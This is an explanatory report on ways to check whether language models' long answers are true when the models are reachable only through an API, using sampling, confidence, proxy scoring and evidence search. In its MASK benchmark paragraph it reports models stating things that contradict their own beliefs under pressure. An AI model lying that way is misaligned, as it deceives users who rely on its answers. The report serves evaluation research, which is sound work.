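# Checking the truthfulness of free-form answers from language models reached only through an API

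## Truthfulness, free-form answers and black-box access

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about medicine, law, history and many other subjects, and the answers range from a sentence to several pages. Some of the statements in these answers are false, and they read just like the true ones. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API (application programming interface), which lets a user's software send text to a company's servers and receive text in return. Someone who doubts an answer from such a model can study the answer, ask again or look things up elsewhere, but cannot inspect the model's internal workings.

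The following answer shows the difficulty on a small scale. It is constructed, not the output of any model:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Prize in Chemistry. That year she was also elected to the French Academy of Sciences. Her courage still inspires people.

Most of this is right. The Nobel Prize website's physics page, *Marie Curie*, gives her birth date as 7 November 1867, her birthplace as Warsaw, and her share of the 1903 prize as one quarter. Its chemistry page, also titled *Marie Curie*, lists her as the only winner of the 1911 prize.

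Curie was never elected. She stood for a vacant seat in January 1911, lost to Édouard Branly, a physicist known for his work on wireless telegraphy, and never stood again. According to Piskurewicz (2011), in *Marie on the Threshold*, 58 members voted. Branly led by 29 votes to 28 in the first round, with one vote for a third man, and won the second by 30 to 28. The two-vote margin also appears in the American Institute of Physics' *Scandal and Recovery (1910 -1913)* and in a November 1911 report in Scientific American's *100 Years Ago* (1911). Those two accounts date the vote to 23 January and Piskurewicz dates it to the 24th, but the difference doesn't affect the claim.

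A careless search could seem to confirm the false sentence, because her husband Pierre entered the same academy in 1905 and she joined the French Academy of Medicine in 1922.

### Truthfulness, faithfulness and honesty

An answer is truthful if nothing it asserts about the world is false. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used this definition for *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. They judged answers by literal truth, roughly as a scientific article or Wikipedia would, so a statement that holds only within astrology counted as false.

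Under this definition, a model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They accepted this odd consequence and scored informativeness separately. Their human baseline, one person, gave true answers to 94% of questions, but answers both true and informative to only 87%. Longer answers also need a separate test for omissions. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, describe one they built at Meta, which checks an answer against a list of what a complete answer should contain and penalises contradictions more heavily than omissions.

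Faithfulness differs from truthfulness in that a text is faithful if it agrees with the source document the model received, whether or not the document is correct. The distinction matters in summarisation, where a summary should add nothing to the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports unfaithful content in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most of it was additions that the article did not support. Over 90% of those additions were also false, so lack of support in the source was a reasonably good sign of falsehood for the summarisers of that time.

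It is a poor stand-in for answers to open questions, because current models often add true details that no reference contains. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the damage. They took 900 answers from three small models, each paired with a short reference answer from a public dataset, and a human annotator marked each one as factually correct or not. Seven language models then judged the same answers under two different rules:

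- Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains even one claim that the reference does not support.
- Under the correctness rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific factual claim (a date, a name, a number) is false.

Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born and the reference reads "Warsaw". The reply "Warsaw, in 1867" fails the faithfulness rule because the reference doesn't support the date, but passes the correctness rule because the reference doesn't contradict it. Such failures were common when GPT-5.4 judged the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B. Under a faithfulness-style instruction, it wrongly failed 110 of the roughly 166 answers that the human had passed. The correctness instruction reduced that number to 20, while the number of bad answers it let through rose only from 1 to 13. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 27 wrongly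 failed answers to 17, so the harm from a badly specified rule depends on which model applies it.

The popular term for all this, "hallucination", blurs the same distinction. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use it only for text that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and they point out that truth must be judged against a standard outside the model. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer matches its training data but is false after the Paris games of 2024. In another, a document places the 2024 games on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

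*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. Testing truthfulness means comparing statements with the world, rather than with the system's beliefs as a test of honesty would. The paper recommends truthfulness over honesty as a public standard, partly because nobody then has to settle what "belief" means for a machine. It also acknowledges that people often do not know what is false, so its working standard targets statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a current system could have recognised as such.

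Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately. They took a model's "belief" to be its consistent answer to neutral questions, then gave it a task that created pressure to state something else. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A high score for knowledge is therefore no evidence of honesty. Honesty doesn't guarantee truth either. If a model consistently answered that Curie won her election, repeating it would be honest but untrue, so a reader who wants to know whether she entered the Academy needs a check on truth.

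### Why free-form answers are hard to grade

Free-form text, also called open-ended generation, has no fixed list of options, unlike a multiple-choice test, and no single correct wording. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. A program can do this by comparing strings if the set has only one member, but in ordinary language the set includes every acceptable paraphrase, and there are too many to list.

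Offering options leaves only one correct answer, but it also changes the task from writing an answer to choosing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose between the options without seeing the question. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, it chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model will write truthful answers.

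A reference answer makes free-form answers much easier to grade accurately. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3 grade free-form responses to mathematics problems and measured its agreement with a rule-based grader, on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it, though answers in mathematics are more clear-cut than in a subject like biography. People who ask a chatbot their own questions rarely have a reference answer, and checking against outside evidence is in effect an attempt to assemble one afterwards.

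Long answers are also harder to label because they usually mix true statements with false ones. Labeling the whole Curie answer "false" ignores its four true statements, while "mostly true" doesn't identify the false one. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a software library of truth-checking methods, therefore scores each claim separately. A claim is a single statement that someone can check by itself.

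Asking for each fact separately doesn't solve the problem either, because a model may get a fact right on its own and wrong in a longer answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports a test of 16 models on 3,000 factual questions, asked once singly and once in bundles of five that called for a longer answer. Almost all the models did better on the single questions. Within the bundles, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth, though part of that drop could be because harder questions came later. The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the percentages are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026, but the warning about method still applies.

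Some sentences cannot be checked. "Her courage still inspires" contains no date, name or number to compare with a record, and a grader who marks it false for lack of evidence has made a mistake. Checking claims one by one can also miss errors in how they fit together. Chen and colleagues give the example of an object's history that is wrong because its milestones are out of order, even though each milestone is correct.

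### Levels of access

How an outsider can check an answer depends on how much of the model they can see. Yaldiz and colleagues sort methods into three levels:

| Access | What the person checking can see |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The text sent to the model and the text it returns |
| Grey-box | The output text and the token probabilities |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activations as well |

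A token is a word or a piece of a word, and its probability (often given as a logarithm, or "logprob") is the likelihood that the model assigned to it while writing. Weights are the model's parameters, and activations are the intermediate values it computes while producing each token. When Yaldiz and colleagues compared methods on two models, they could run the white-box methods on Llama-3-8B, whose weights are public, but not on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves through an API. The provider decides whether an API user gets grey-box or only black-box access.

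"Black box" also commonly refers to a model whose workings are hard to explain. Luo and Specia (2024) use the term this way in *From Understanding to Utilization*, and they apply it even to models whose weights anyone can download. Models with downloadable weights are white-box in the access sense.

Many checks, at all three levels, produce a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible correct-wrong pairs (all except 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

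Long answers are harder to check than short ones. In the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues, LARS, a trained grey-box method, scored 0.852 on the same measure for GPT-4o-mini's short answers to trivia questions and 0.640 for claims from biographies the model wrote. Labelling errors may explain some of the drop, because an automatic procedure based on Google searches labelled the biography claims true or false.

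### The gap in 2023 and the usual order of checking

Most early work on false output dealt with easier cases. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on having a model check and correct its own output with tools such as a search engine, reviews this work. Researchers had built detectors for summarisation, dialogue and turning tables into text. They had mostly studied models trained for one such task, and had mostly tested whether the output was faithful to its source. The paper describes the truthfulness of open-ended text as "less studied, especially for LLMs which may only be accessed via APIs". An open question comes with no source document to compare the answer with, and an API hides the model's internals, so a checker can use neither.

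Three years later, the standard approach is what Chen and colleagues call decompose-search-verify, which they describe as the dominant way to measure the accuracy of long answers. With a correction step added, the steps are as follows.

1. Split the answer into claims. The Curie answer yields five: the birthplace, the birth year, the two prizes and the election. The sentence about courage drops out as uncheckable.
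2. Search for evidence on each claim, meaning text from outside the model, such as a web page or a database entry.
3. Judge each claim against its evidence. The checker, which is a model or program and may be the very model that wrote the answer, gives a verdict: supported, contradicted, or not settled by the evidence. The vote of January 1911 contradicts the election claim.
4. Revise what the evidence contradicts. The sentence might become "In 1911 she also stood for the French Academy of Sciences, and lost by two votes."
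5. Score the answer. The usual figure is factual precision, the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports. For the original Curie answer it is 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

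## What an API hides and which checks that rules out

To write one token, a language model passes the question and the answer so far through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and the model turns the last list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token and repeats the process. An API user often receives only the text of the chosen tokens. The activations and probabilities contain some information about how uncertain the model was, and researchers have built several kinds of check that use them.

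### Token probabilities

Suppose a model writes that the French Academy of Sciences "elected" Marie Curie. If the model gave "elected" a probability of 0.95, it was unlikely to write any other word. If the probability was 0.3, it could easily have written something else, perhaps "rejected", so the claim should be checked.

An appendix to the CRITIC paper by Gou and colleagues gives three ways of turning such probabilities into a single score. Write pᵢ for the probability of the i-th token, given the question and all the earlier tokens, and n for the number of tokens:

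| Score | Formula | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, sign reversed | −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) | LM Probs |
| The same, divided by length | −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n | Norm Entropy |
| Least likely token | −log of the smallest pᵢ | Max Entropy |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum in the first row.

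The paper labels all three scores "confidence", but larger values mean more uncertainty. The formulas negate the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so a certain token contributes 0 and an unlikely one contributes a large positive number. Anyone who used the formulas as printed to rank answers from most to least trustworthy would get the order backwards, and an AUROC of 0.73 would come out as 0.27. The reported AUROCs for these scores are all above 0.5, so the experiment presumably had the direction right.

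The three scores react to different things. Here they are for three invented texts, using natural logarithms:

| Text | Total | Divided by length | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, each with probability 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20 tokens, each with probability 0.85 | 3.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 19 tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.10 | 3.28 | 0.16 | 2.30 |

The total makes the second text look four times as doubtful as the first, only because it is longer. Dividing by length corrects this but makes the last two texts look identical, although one contains a word to which the model gave a very low probability. This is a problem for long answers, where a wrong date may take up one or two tokens among several hundred. Scoring by the least likely token exposes such a word, but it also causes false alarms, because an unusual but harmless phrase produces the same spike.

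Gou and colleagues tested the three scores on ChatGPT in 2023, using 500 questions from each of three question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference was high enough. The least likely token did best on all three datasets, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.75. The total gave 0.71 to 0.73. Dividing the total by length helped on one dataset and hurt on the other two, giving 0.69 to 0.72. All three scores are useful but fairly weak signals. The answers were also short, and the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues showed that scores of this kind can do worse on claims from longer texts.

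The probabilities are a weak guide to truth partly because they apply to words rather than to claims. A model might split its probability between "Warsaw" and "the Polish capital", so that each looks doubtful even though both name the same city. More dangerously, a model that has learned a popular misconception from many web pages can write it with near certainty. Gou and colleagues warn that high certainty does not make an answer true.

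Some checks that seem to need only text also use token probabilities. To measure how well CRITIC detects errors, Gou and colleagues asked the model to choose among four options, from "absolutely correct" to "absolutely wrong", but computed the score from the probabilities of the option letters.

### Classifiers on hidden activations

With white-box access, a checker can also read the model's activations, in the hope that they separate true from false even where the model's text doesn't. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, cite work by Azaria and Mitchell in which a small classifier estimates truthfulness from activations. To train such a classifier, a researcher generally takes statements that people have already labelled true or false, runs each one through the language model and saves the activations of one layer, typically several thousand numbers. The classifier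 learns which patterns in those numbers go with true statements and which with false ones. To check a new statement, the researcher runs it through the same model and gives the same layer's activations to the classifier, which estimates the chance that the statement is true.

An API user can't train or run a classifier on the model's activations, because they never leave the provider's servers. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text as that model's only form of output. A classifier trained on an open model's activations can't be directly applied to another model either, because the 1,200th number in one model's list of activations has no fixed relation to the 1,200th in another's.

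Access to a model's activations does not guarantee a better check, so it is unclear how much an outsider loses without it. Gupta and colleagues compared their own method with INSIDE, which uses the activations behind several answers to measure how far those answers agree in meaning, without training a classifier. They tested both methods on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three sets of questions. INSIDE scored lower in all six comparisons, with scores of 0.54 to 0.68 against 0.66 to 0.84 for their method. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores the proportion of answers that are wrong. But this was only one activation method, tested on small models by the developers of a rival method, and a trained classifier might have done better.

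### What the providers allowed in late 2026

In 2023, Gou and colleagues could still use ChatGPT's token probabilities, but users of OpenAI's strongest models can no longer get them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, access depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers. At any effort other than "none", developers must remove the options that return token probabilities (logprobs and top_logprobs) from their requests, along with two sampling controls, temperature and top_p. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the guide covers, has a "none" setting, so both are black boxes in the strict sense.

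GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have the setting, so a developer can apparently switch reasoning off and get the probabilities back. This helps someone who uses one of those models without reasoning anyway, but not someone who wants to check an answer from Astra, because the probabilities would be for a different model's answer.

Losing the sampling controls also limits checks that ask the same question many times and compare the answers, because the user can still repeat the question but can't control how much the answers vary. Before a model picks a token, it divides its raw score for each candidate by the temperature and converts the results to probabilities. At a temperature near 0 it picks the top candidate almost every time, and at higher temperatures its picks vary more. The top_p setting restricts the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities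 add up to at least p.

Anthropic has withdrawn the same controls. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, its API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or the related top_k to anything but the default. According to the company's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, setting temperature to 0 on earlier models "never guaranteed identical outputs".

Some other restrictions affect a checker less directly. Models from Opus 4.7 on don't accept prefilled replies, in which the developer writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues it. A developer could once use "The verdict is" to get a one-word judgement, but now has to request a fixed output format. These models also omit their reasoning text by default, and a developer who opts in gets only a summary. The summary may leave out details that could have been useful leads, such as the model switching between two dates before settling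 on one.

Claude Opus 5.5 has further restrictions, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Developers can no longer turn off its reasoning, and the model may decline requests that push it to reproduce that reasoning in its answer. The API also rejects requests that force the model to call a tool, such as a web search before every verdict, so developers can only describe in the prompt when the tool applies. They can work around this by having a program run the search and paste the results into the prompt. The list of supported features has no option for returning token probabilities.

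The table shows what this leaves for someone checking answers from these two models.

| Check | Signal needed | Available for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, its average, or the least likely token | Probability of each token in the answer | No for Astra; not a listed feature of Opus 5.5 |
| Comparing the top few candidates for a token | Probabilities of the alternatives | No for Astra; not a listed feature of Opus 5.5 |
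| Classifier on hidden activations | Activations from inside the model | No |
| Repeated answers at a chosen temperature | Control over sampling | No |
| Repeated answers at the default settings | Text | Yes |
| Asking the model how sure it is | Text | Yes, as words or a number in the reply |
| Scoring the answer with an open model | Text, and another model's weights | Yes, on the checker's own hardware |
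| Comparing claims with outside evidence | Text, and a search tool or database | Yes |

### Scoring the text with an open model

A checker who can't get a model's own probabilities can use another model's, which is known as proxy scoring. The checker gives the question and the finished answer to a model with public weights and reads off the probability it assigns to each token. The three formulas then apply unchanged. The second model generally needs public weights because OpenAI's API setting, even on the models that still offer it, returns probabilities only for text that the model itself writes, and here the answer already exists.

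The weakness is that the probabilities now reflect the stand-in's knowledge. A small open model usually contains less information about obscure people and places than a flagship model, so it may assign a low probability to a true claim about a minor chemist. It may also assign a high probability to a false claim that fits a familiar pattern, such as that a double Nobel laureate was a member of her national academy. A stand-in with older training data may give a low probability to a correct answer that depends on recent events, such as Paris as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The stand-in also lacks the web pages and hidden reasoning that the original model may have used.

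Gupta and colleagues' ConFactCheck method is similar to proxy scoring, but it doesn't score the original text directly. It picks out the key facts in each sentence, such as names and numbers, and a small trained model writes a question about each one. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the text, answers the questions, and a judge (GPT-4.1-mini) compares the answers with the original. In one example, the text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags the years in the text.

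A second test is then applied to the facts that pass, using the probabilities of the top five candidates for each token of the new answer. If one candidate is much more probable than the rest, the method treats the model as confident and accepts the fact. If the five are almost equally probable, it rejects the fact even though the answers matched. A user of GPT-6 Astra couldn't run this second test on Astra, but could run it on an open model.

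Gupta and colleagues did much the same with WikiBio, a set of passages that GPT-3 wrote about the subjects of 238 Wikipedia articles, with a label for each sentence. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to check the text, which neither model had written. The two models scored 0.86 and 0.85 on the precision-recall measure, while a method based on repeated samples reached 0.92 and 0.90. One model can evidently detect some of another's mistakes, but the conditions here were favorable. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and had much less factual knowledge than the models that companies now sell through APIs. The subjects also came from the longest fifth of Wikipedia articles, so the two small models had probably seen a good deal about them in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model of this size could check Astra on an obscure subject.

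### Answers that change

Unlike a published article, a chatbot's answer may change from one day to the next, so a verdict on one answer doesn't necessarily apply to later ones.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested leading models by asking them the same questions every day. After ten weeks, in October 2026, it published its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For this phase, staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, using benchmark answers they had written. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff assessed the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded.

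Answers to many of the questions were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Errors of time and place seem to have been more common. Some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four. Whether such a claim is true can depend on the date and the part of the country, so a checker has to settle both before giving a verdict.

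Publishing a correction doesn't reliably fix chatbots' answers. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims in circulation. Several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact's fact-checkers had written about the subject.

Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. Google DeepMind's test Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer simple questions correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4%. Sampling one correct answer therefore doesn't show that the next user will get one.

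An outsider who sees an answer change often can't tell why. Sampling may have produced different words, a web search may have returned a new page, or the provider may have changed the model. Some providers offer snapshots, which are named versions that a developer can lock in to keep a model's behaviour the same. The snapshot list for GPT-6 Astra has a single entry, "gpt-6-astra", with no date, so developers can't tell from the name whether the model has changed. Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed model ID, which narrows the possible causes, but customers have to trust the company's description. A checker can work around these limits by storing the exact text of each answer with the date, model name and settings, and attaching the verdict to that stored text.

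### When the API and the consumer product differ

Most people use language models through an app or a website, where the company may add its own instructions, a search tool and safety filters. Researchers usually test through the API because a program can send thousands of questions that way. Their results may therefore not match what the public sees.

This became a point of dispute before the United States midterm elections of November 2026. McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a test of seven chatbots with real voters' questions. The Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before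 Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had gone through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is plausible, because some safeguards could be built into the app instead of the model. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists one possible example, directing people to accurate voting information. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results through the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards don't explain the error rate.

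A similar argument arose in 2024 over Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, which reported on a test of several models' election answers through their APIs and conceded that the web versions might have done better or worse. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2, the Meta model tested, was for developers and not for the public. Proof News pointed out that developers build apps and websites on these same APIs, so voters may well see the answers without knowing where they come from. Both positions have some merit. An API test is good evidence about the API and about products that use it in a similar way. To draw conclusions about the consumer app, the tester also needs to ask it at least a sample of the same questions.

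### Text, repeated queries and outside tools

Users of these flagship APIs can check an answer only through its text, repeated queries and outside tools. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so repeating a 500-token answer twenty times costs about 50 cents, excluding any reasoning tokens. That is a small expense for one important answer, but a service that checked a million answers a day this way would spend about $500,000 daily.

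Looking up facts to check an answer requires no special access to the model. Gou and colleagues designed CRITIC to need only a few worked examples in the prompt and tools that take and return text. Astra's API includes a web search tool, but developers who want to control the search can run their own and give the results to any model that reads text.

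## Checking by repeated answers and stated confidence

An API user who doubts an answer can ask the question again or ask the model how sure it is. Repetition helps because a model that learned a fact from many sources tends to give it every time, while one that is guessing may give Marie Curie's birth year as 1867 in one answer and 1865 in the next. Neither check needs outside evidence, but both measure how consistent or confident the model's answers are, which is only loosely related to whether they are true.

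### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to answers of paragraph length. Their method has four steps.

1. Generate the answer to be checked. They set the temperature to 0.
2. Send the same prompt N more times at a higher temperature. They drew 20 samples at a temperature of 1.
3. Compare every sentence of the first answer with every sample. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sample and one sentence, and answers yes or no to the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?"
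4. Count each yes as 0, each no as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, then average over the samples.

A sentence that 16 of the 20 samples support scores 4/20, or 0.2. Higher scores mean more disagreement, and so more doubt.

This takes a lot of computing. The test passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one passage took 20 extra passages and 160 yes-or-no judgements. Manakul and colleagues also tried versions that need less computing. One uses a small model trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another) and averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. Another counts how often each word in the sentence appears in the samples and scores the sentence by its rarest word, since a name or date that appears in only one of 20 samples is probably a guess.

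They tested the method on WikiBio passages that they generated with GPT-3 for this purpose. Annotators labelled 1,908 sentences and found major inaccuracies in 40%, minor ones in 33% and none in 27%. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| Average token probability from a stand-in model, LLaMA-30B | 0.754 | 0.413 |
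| GPT-3's own average token probability | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| GPT-3's own least likely token | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.925 | 0.661 |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no version | 0.934 | 0.671 |
| Yes-or-no version with a Wikipedia paragraph in place of the samples | 0.936 | 0.731 |

Repeated answers did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities, even though the method uses only text. Checking against the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article worked as well as checking against 20 samples for finding inaccurate sentences, and better for recognising accurate ones. For whole passages, the correlation with human scores was 0.86 with the Wikipedia paragraph and 0.78 with 20 samples. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only to 0.76.

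These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 made a mistake in almost three out of four sentences, and many of its passages were entirely invented. Newer models make fewer such errors, so those that remain may be harder to detect by comparing repeated answers.

### Counting answers and grouping them by meaning

If the answers are short, a checker can simply count them. The self-consistency score is

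C = n_maj / K

where K is the number of samples and n_maj is the number that give the most common answer. Researchers first used self-consistency to improve accuracy, by returning the majority answer, and later took C as a measure of confidence.

Counting breaks down when the same answer comes in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sorting the samples into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The spread over the groups is then

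H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the samples in group k. The standard version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities to estimate these shares. The text-only version just counts the samples, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year Pierre Curie entered the French Academy of Sciences. Seven answers give 1905 in various wordings, two give 1902 and one gives 1903 (the counts are invented). With natural logarithms,

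H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. The self-consistency score C is 0.7 here. If the three minority answers had named three different years, C would still be 0.7, but H would rise to 0.94, because entropy also depends on how much the minority answers differ from each other.

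A long answer needs an extra step because two versions can differ without disagreeing, as when one biography covers the person's family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy over those three and the original claim, and averaged the results over the claim's questions.

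Their largest test used sentence-length answers from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from wording alone and 0.687 for a classifier on the models' hidden states.

The method can wrongly separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Correct answers can also differ. The number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the jurisdiction, so answers of 6 and 12 may both be right.

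### Asking the model how sure it is

A checker can also ask the model to state its confidence in its answer, either as a number from 0 to 100 or in words such as "certain", "likely" and "unsure". Numbers are easier to rank and to compare with results. Stating a confidence adds only a few words to one answer, so it requires far less output than sampling many answers.

Stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose half of a model's claims are false, and it gives 95% confidence to every true claim and 90% to every false one. Its AUROC would be 1, the maximum, but a reader who trusted everything above 85% would accept all the false claims. A good ranking is enough to decide which claims to search first, but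 accepting claims without a search requires good calibration.

The limited evidence on calibration is discouraging. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had gpt-4.1-mini rate its confidence in its answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 32 percentage points. The gap for self-consistency was about as large, at 30 points. The program could extract confidence ratings for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and three of 50 competition mathematics problems. The ratings on the mathematics problems hardly varied from 92%, although the model usually got such problems wrong.

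Reasoning before answering may make a model's confidence less reliable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites one study in which reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. In another study it cites, models trained to reason became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply.

For factual claims, a model's stated confidence sometimes ranks correct answers above incorrect ones as well as repeated sampling does, and it takes fewer model calls. In the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.836 on trivia questions, against 0.813 for semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated samples. On claims from biographies, the scores were 0.717 and 0.681. On school mathematics, stated confidence did worse, with 0.652 against 0.735 for semantic entropy.

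### When the model repeats its mistake

A false claim that the model makes every time will pass all the repetition checks. Suppose the Curie answer from the start of the report also mentioned that she joined the French Academy of Medicine in 1922, which is true but little known. A checker draws 20 more answers and finds the following (the counts are invented):

| Claim | True? | Samples that support it | SelfCheckGPT score |
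|---|---|---|---|
| She was elected to the French Academy of Sciences in 1911 | No | 17 of 20 | 0.15 |
| She joined the French Academy of Medicine in 1922 | Yes | 9 of 20 | 0.55 |

The false claim looks much safer than the true one. The other 11 samples may omit the Academy of Medicine claim, as a short biography might, rather than contradict it, but the yes-or-no version counts an omission as lack of support. Asking about each claim directly would remove that problem but not the main one, which is that a false claim can look safer than a true one. If direct questions produced the same 17-to-3 and 9-to-11 splits, semantic entropy would be at most 0.59 nats for the false claim and at least 0.69 for the true one, however the remaining answers were divided.

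Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it isn't meant to catch misconceptions the model learned from its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether detection methods catch errors that a model repeats. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions and drew 15 more samples for each. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they called the answer a self-consistent error. They then measured how well each method separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. It often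 did worse than guessing because the samples for a self-consistent error barely differ in meaning, while those for some correct answers vary a little, which makes the correct answers look more doubtful.

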